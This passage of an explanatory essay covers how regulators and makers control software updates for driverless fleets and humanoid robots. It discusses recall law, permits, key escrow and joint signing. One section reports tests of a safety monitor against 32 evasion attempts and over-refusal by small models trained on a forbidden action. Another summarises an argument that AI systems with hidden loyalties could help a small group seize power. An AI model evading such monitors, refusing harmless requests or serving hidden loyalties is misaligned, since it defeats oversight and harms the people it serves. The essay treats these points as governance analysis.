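Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the manufacturer an electronic message. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h) covers 1.3 km in that time, so some cars may reach a fire before they receive the instruction. A car that has already stalled, as hundreds did in the San Francisco power cut, can't follow the instruction.

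Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements. The deployment rules are weaker than that, because they require an override to work for police and firefighters only if the car has one. If the car has none, a firefighter beside it still depends on a phone line and a remote assistant.

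### American recall law starts with a defect

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve software before a fleet receives it. Waymo needed no federal permission for the August 2025 release that led its cars to pass school buses. The recall law applied only once Waymo or NHTSA found a safety defect.

A manufacturer can use an over-the-air update to repair a defect without telling anyone that the defect existed. In late September 2021, Tesla sent cars an update to help Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but filed no recall notice. NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot, and that investigation led to the recall of two million cars in 2023. In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk. It must file within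 five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. The agency then posted the letter on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

In the letter, NHTSA states its position on the law but doesn't decide whether Tesla's update was a repair of this kind. It asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, why. It also asked for the dates of every release of the feature, including silent running, and whether Tesla thought the update would have changed the earlier crashes. Failing to answer could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day, with a maximum of about $115 million.

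A maker can still argue that an update is an improvement, not a repair. Better detection of lights at night, for example, could be either. The distinction matters because a recall filing puts the fault, the affected vehicles and the dates on the public record. Almost everything known about the cause of Waymo's school-bus fault comes from such a filing.

If a maker refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation and a public meeting. The maker can challenge the order in court, where the government has to prove the defect. This process could take far longer than a software release, so the disputed version might no longer be on the road by the time a judge rules.

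It is less clear whether a court could make a company write and sign particular software. In 2003, a US federal appeals court rejected an order that made a company turn a car's emergency-call system into a listening device, because doing so stopped the system from working for its customer. In 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to create software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in, so no higher court settled the question. Both cases were about surveillance, whereas a judge who ordered a safety repair could rely on recall law.

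### A permit can stop a service first

California can act before anyone has proved a defect, because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate. An applicant has to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and describe a safety case.

Once a service is running, the department can reduce the number of cars, limit the roads and hours they can use, or require a person on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect at once. Engadget reports that the department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on this ground after three of them entered work zones in Burlingame. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but it has to obey the restriction in the meantime. The department lifts a restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the problem is fixed.

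It can also immediately suspend cars with an open federal recall of their driving system, which could mean every car a company runs if the whole fleet shares the fault. A maker therefore has a reason to finish installing a remedy before it files the recall, although the federal five-day deadline limits how long it can wait.

The permit covers where and when the cars drive much more closely than how they drive. A company needs approval before it makes any of these changes:

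- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road or a new area;
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph (24 km/h) above the approved one;
- removal of a condition, such as fog, in which the cars had been unable to operate;
- a new make or model of car;
- different days or hours.

An ordinary software release isn't on the list. Waymo would need approval to extend its service into a new town, which would require an updated safety case and 25,000 miles of testing, but it wouldn't need to apply for an amended permit to replace the network that decides when to wait for a school bus.

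Releases are left out for a practical reason. Reviewing every one would delay urgent fixes, and officials can't tell from a network's weights how it will drive. But retraining can change any behaviour, so a release may alter the risk more than an extra hour of evening service does. The department could at least learn which releases cause trouble. It receives each car's mileage every quarter and can ask for the software version involved in an incident. If it also collected the date each car changed release, it could calculate incident rates by release, which no maker appears to publish.

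### Rules for the update process

Europe and many other countries regulate how carmakers manage updates. Under UN Regulation 156, which has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024, a maker must show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing updates. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must protect updates from tampering, know which cars can take each update, and tell the driver what the update will change. If an installation fails, the car must return to its previous software or to a safe state.

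Before each update, the maker also assesses whether it could affect anything an authority has approved and, if so, has to go back to that authority. This is why Tesla needed approval from the Dutch vehicle authority to change its speed margin in Europe, while in the United States it introduced Mad Max mode first and NHTSA asked questions afterwards.

This arrangement is weak because the maker makes the first assessment but can't list in advance which behaviours retraining will change. ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, helps engineers organise the same work, from planning an update to checking that it suits each vehicle. It doesn't specify how well the updated car has to drive.

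China has imposed similar requirements on new types of car since January 2026. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file updates with the government before sending them out. An update that adds a higher level of automated driving needs approval, and carmakers may not use updates to hide defects. Filing lets officials see updates earlier than American recall law does, though they may learn little from a description of a new network about how it will behave on the road.

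Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how each authorised model drives, including after updates. A person in the driving seat isn't liable for driving offences while the car drives itself. The cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the government. A similar failure made the consequences of Cruise's San Francisco crash much worse for that company. In 2025, the government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

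| Rules | Official approval before an ordinary release | Power over a fleet in service |
|---|---|---|
| US recall law | None | Recall, which the maker can fight in court |
| California's permit | None, unless it changes an item on the state's list | Restriction or suspension, at once for an imminent hazard |
| UN Regulation 156 | If the update affects an approved function | The authority can withdraw the certificate or approval |
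| China's vehicle rules | Filing, with approval for higher levels of automation | Recall and control over permits |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on the conditions of authorisation | The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

### Humanoids fall between the rules

No American agency issues operating permits for humanoids. In a warehouse, workplace-safety law applies mainly to the employer, who can't rewrite the robot's software. In a home, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, much as NHTSA does for cars. A robot that works in a shop among staff and customers may fall under both OSHA and the commission, and neither has a rule for robot updates comparable to UN Regulation 156.

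The most specific law will soon be the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robots but not road vehicles. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, it requires that control systems keep them within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at all times to keep them safe. The second requirement is close to a legal duty to build corrigible machines, but the regulation doesn't settle who should be able to correct them after the maker sells them.

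The law requires an outside body to assess any safety function that uses machine learning and is fully or partly self-evolving. Suppose a humanoid's policy keeps learning while a fixed rule limits its speed near people. If that rule is the safety function, the robot may not need this assessment. Makers therefore have a reason to keep the safeguard separate from the learned model, which also helps the safeguard keep working after updates. However, the policy could then receive less scrutiny, and a speed limit near people can't prevent every injury.

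The regulation is unclear about which robots count as self-evolving. Nguyen and colleagues use a strict definition for humanoids: a change must come from the robot's experience or from human feedback, it must last, and the robot must be able to start the process itself. A network that engineers retrain at headquarters and send out each month would fail the third condition, even if the robots' behaviour changed as much as a self-evolving robot's.

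Customers who write their own programs may take on legal duties too. If a laboratory changes a robot's software in a way that the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard, the laboratory can count as the manufacturer under the regulation. A small research group could then have to prove the safety of a machine it didn't design.

China has started by identifying individual robots. A standards committee backed by the industry ministry launched a national register of humanoids on 22 May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Each robot gets a 29-digit code, with two digits for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. Xinhua reports a rule of "no code, no market access" and says that makers must recall robots with common defects and that scrapped robots cannot be resold. It describes all three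 requirements as mandatory. It is less clear how the authorities would punish a breach, since the system comes from a standards committee.

The code is useful for a recall because it shows which robots a maker has sold, information that outsiders lack elsewhere. But it identifies a robot's hardware and not its software version, so two robots of the same model could run different policies under codes that differ only in the serial number. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the system also logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data. Those records could partly show which software a robot runs if they include each software change. The platform tracks a robot from development to recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*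 (2026), but none of these accounts mentions a way for officials to use it to stop a robot.

### Fixed authority for a robot that keeps learning

A robot's serial number and version number don't show how it has changed through learning. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose tying the robot's identity to what people have authorised it to do.

Before the robot starts work, its operator finalizes a contract that sets out the robot's purpose, its forbidden actions, the bodies it may use and who may update it. A short code calculated from the contract, called a hash, serves as the robot's identity. If anyone changes a word of the contract, the hash changes. The contract doesn't include the robot's weights, so the robot can learn and keep the same identity in the records.

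The system then works as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A separate monitor works out what the action would affect.
3. If the effect falls within the contract, the monitor permits the action and adds it to a signed log.
4. If it falls outside, the monitor refuses.
5. The robot can gain wider authority only if the operator signs a new contract, which creates a new public hash.

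A robot that learns that a glass shelf bends, and that it should grip objects lower down, could keep that lesson without asking. If it generalised the lesson into a rule that it may exceed its grip limit whenever it is uncertain, the monitor would have to block that rule. A new body or a new supplier for the underlying model would also need a signature. Without this requirement, an operator might not know that its robots had a different planner, because suppliers can replace a model that runs on their servers while keeping its name. Qin and colleagues know of no robotics incident of this kind.

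Tests of the monitor in software used 32 attempts to get around it. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let through 75% of the attempts. Checking for forbidden text reduced this to 50%, and checking file paths reduced it to 25%. A monitor that traced what each action actually touched let none through. Even if the 32 attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9%. The result is also weaker evidence because the designers knew some of the tricks when they built that type of monitor.

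The same researchers tried two approaches that need fewer resources. Teaching small language models that a specific action was forbidden mostly made them more cautious in general, so they also refused harmless requests. Testing behaviour to detect whether a model had been swapped didn't work either, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 test questions. A longer test might distinguish them, but a replacement model could still behave differently in situations the test doesn't cover.

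The monitor's task is much harder on a physical robot. Software can record exactly which file a program changed, but whether swinging a box will hurt someone depends on the person's next step, which no log can record in advance. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the monitor judges effects correctly, and that doing so for unrestricted actions remains an unsolved problem. They suggest limiting the robot to a set of well-defined commands. They have built a system of this kind and disclose their stake in it. They know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life.

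The proposal would make changes of authority visible, which serial and version numbers don't do, but it wouldn't ensure that those changes are wise. An operator who has to approve 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them. Qin and colleagues also leave open who should govern the operator. A careless or malicious operator could sign a dangerous contract, which the monitor would then enforce.

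### When the maker disappears

All these arrangements assume that someone can still send updates. Fisker, an American electric-car maker, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024 with roughly 11,000 of its Ocean SUVs on the road. A leasing company agreed to buy about 3,300 unsold cars, then learned that Fisker couldn't simply move the cars' data to a server it didn't own. The leasing company had to negotiate continued access to the software and cloud service. Private owners formed an association to look for parts and keep the software working. Their cars still drove, but without updates, a shared software fault could have remained in all of them.

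Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced its closure in December 2024. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so it would have lost its main function when they shut down. Embodied then released a last update that, if installed in time, let owners keep the robot working by connecting it to a server they ran themselves. Giving control to thousands of families was reasonable for a small tabletop robot, but it would be riskier for a 90 kg humanoid whose balance software only a few engineers understand.

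In California, privately owned self-driving cars could also become illegal to use in self-driving mode if their manufacturer went bankrupt, even if their software still worked. Their use depends on the manufacturer keeping its permit, which the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend if the manufacturer can no longer show that it could pay for damage. This protects other road users from a fleet that nobody maintains, but someone who bought such a car because they can't drive would be left without transport.

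The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers of connected products to supply security updates for at least five years. Most of its duties start in December 2027. A company that closes must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users, but the duty to supply updates has little effect once the company has no staff.

Under key escrow, the maker deposits its signing key with an independent body, which may release it only if the maker fails or stops repairing serious faults. The body could split the key into five parts and give each to a different custodian, so that any three could rebuild it. Without the source code, training data, test scenes and servers, the key's holder could sign an update but not write a safe one. Whoever takes over the updates would also need money, perhaps from a fund that the maker pays into for every machine it sells. Each copy of the key would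 also give intruders another target.

### When others can't trust the maker

A maker that is still in business and has a valid key can also be the danger. In 2025, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter tested them inside a mountain to isolate the buses from outside signals, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025). It found that the Yutong bus's cameras had no internet connection, so the maker couldn't watch passengers through them.

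Yutong could, however, reach the battery and power controls through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. It could therefore disable a bus remotely, at least in theory, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Ruter announced stricter security requirements after the test.

Yutong denies that it can control the buses. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports its statement that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. This doesn't fully answer Ruter's finding, because a company that promises to ask for approval can still have a connection that would work without it. However, there is no public evidence that Yutong has ever switched off a bus, and the connection wasn't well hidden, though one might expect it to be if it had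 been installed for sabotage.

The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, so its maker had no remote access to it, but a technician would have to visit every bus to repair a software fault. The Yutong bus had a single access point to its critical functions, and the operator can easily isolate that point. An operator could keep this access point closed except for updates it has agreed to, which would give Ruter the final say and still allow remote repair.

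A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans the sale of passenger cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. It exempts some older software, provided that no such company maintains or alters it after March 2026. This condition shows that the government is also concerned about who can change the code later. The rule doesn't cover humanoids or address misuse by an American maker or the American government.

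On a call with investors in October 2025, Elon Musk said he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus, unless he had a "strong influence" over it. He was arguing for more voting power, but said he wasn't asking for control. In November, shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company if Tesla meets its targets.

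The remark was informal, and Tesla had no such army, but it accurately describes how control over a fleet works. Whoever can appoint and dismiss a company's managers can influence the employees who sign its updates, even without access to the signing keys. Musk worried that shareholders might remove him, though people outside the company might worry more about a leader whom nobody could remove.

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Machines that replaced those people and obeyed only one leader would remove that check. They also warn that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, and that systems with hidden loyalties could appear to serve an institution until a critical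 moment.

This argument is about future systems, and today's fleets give it little direct support. A humanoid that needs a barrier around it in a warehouse can't take over a government building. But the argument exposes a problem with corrigibility. A machine that always accepts correction from whoever holds the right key will accept it from a thief, a corrupt manager or an unlawful government that has the key. Making a fleet easier to correct therefore makes it easier to misuse, unless someone else can block the key holder's orders.

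### Dividing the keys

Joint signing could provide that block. The machines would accept a release only if, for example, both the maker and an independent safety body had signed it. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of approving a harmful release and a 5% chance of being unavailable or wrongly refusing a good one. If their decisions are independent, the results are as follows.

| Signatures required | Harmful release gets through | Good release doesn't |
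|---|---|---|
| The maker's alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three parties works better than relying on one signer, because no single party can approve a bad release or block a good one. The third signer could be the fleet's operator or, for private cars, a body that represents owners.

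The hard part is making the safety body's check independent of the maker's. If the body only reads the maker's test report, an error in the report will mislead both, and the chance of a harmful release stays close to 1%. The body would need its own test scenes and people who can run them. It would also have to decide what counts as harmful, which could mean settling disputes like the one over Tesla's rolling stop.

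Reviewing a fix delays it, though often by less time than the maker has already taken. Waymo linked 12 citations over 51 days to its school-bus fault, about one every four days. At that rate, a three-day review of the hotfix would have added less than one citation on average. The same delay could be disastrous if an intruder were steering the cars. A maker could therefore keep the power to send an emergency fix without the other signers' approval, provided that they review it within days and can force a rollback.

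Requiring fewer signatures for limits than for new abilities would also save time. One party could lower a fleet's top speed or take it off freeways, but raising the speed or installing a new policy would need two parties to sign. Qin and colleagues' contract similarly requires the operator's signature only for wider authority. Requiring fewer signatures suits most limits but not an immediate stop, which can leave cars in freeway lanes and make some robots fall.

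A regulator could also hold its own stop key, which would work even if the maker refused to cooperate or no longer existed. Under California's rules, officials send their orders to the manufacturer, whose staff and software then instruct the cars. Going through the manufacturer takes longer, but the company can choose a safer way to stop the cars and can object if an order looks forged or unlawful. With a direct key, an official could halt every driverless taxi in a city during a protest before anyone could object.

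If a regulator did have such a key, the machines could require a judge's signature as well, and the order could expire automatically. California's emergency closures already have a set duration, which officials can extend. A stop order that expired after 24 hours unless a court renewed it would leave time to deal with a dangerous software release, and anyone who wanted to keep the fleet off the road for longer would have to explain why to the court.
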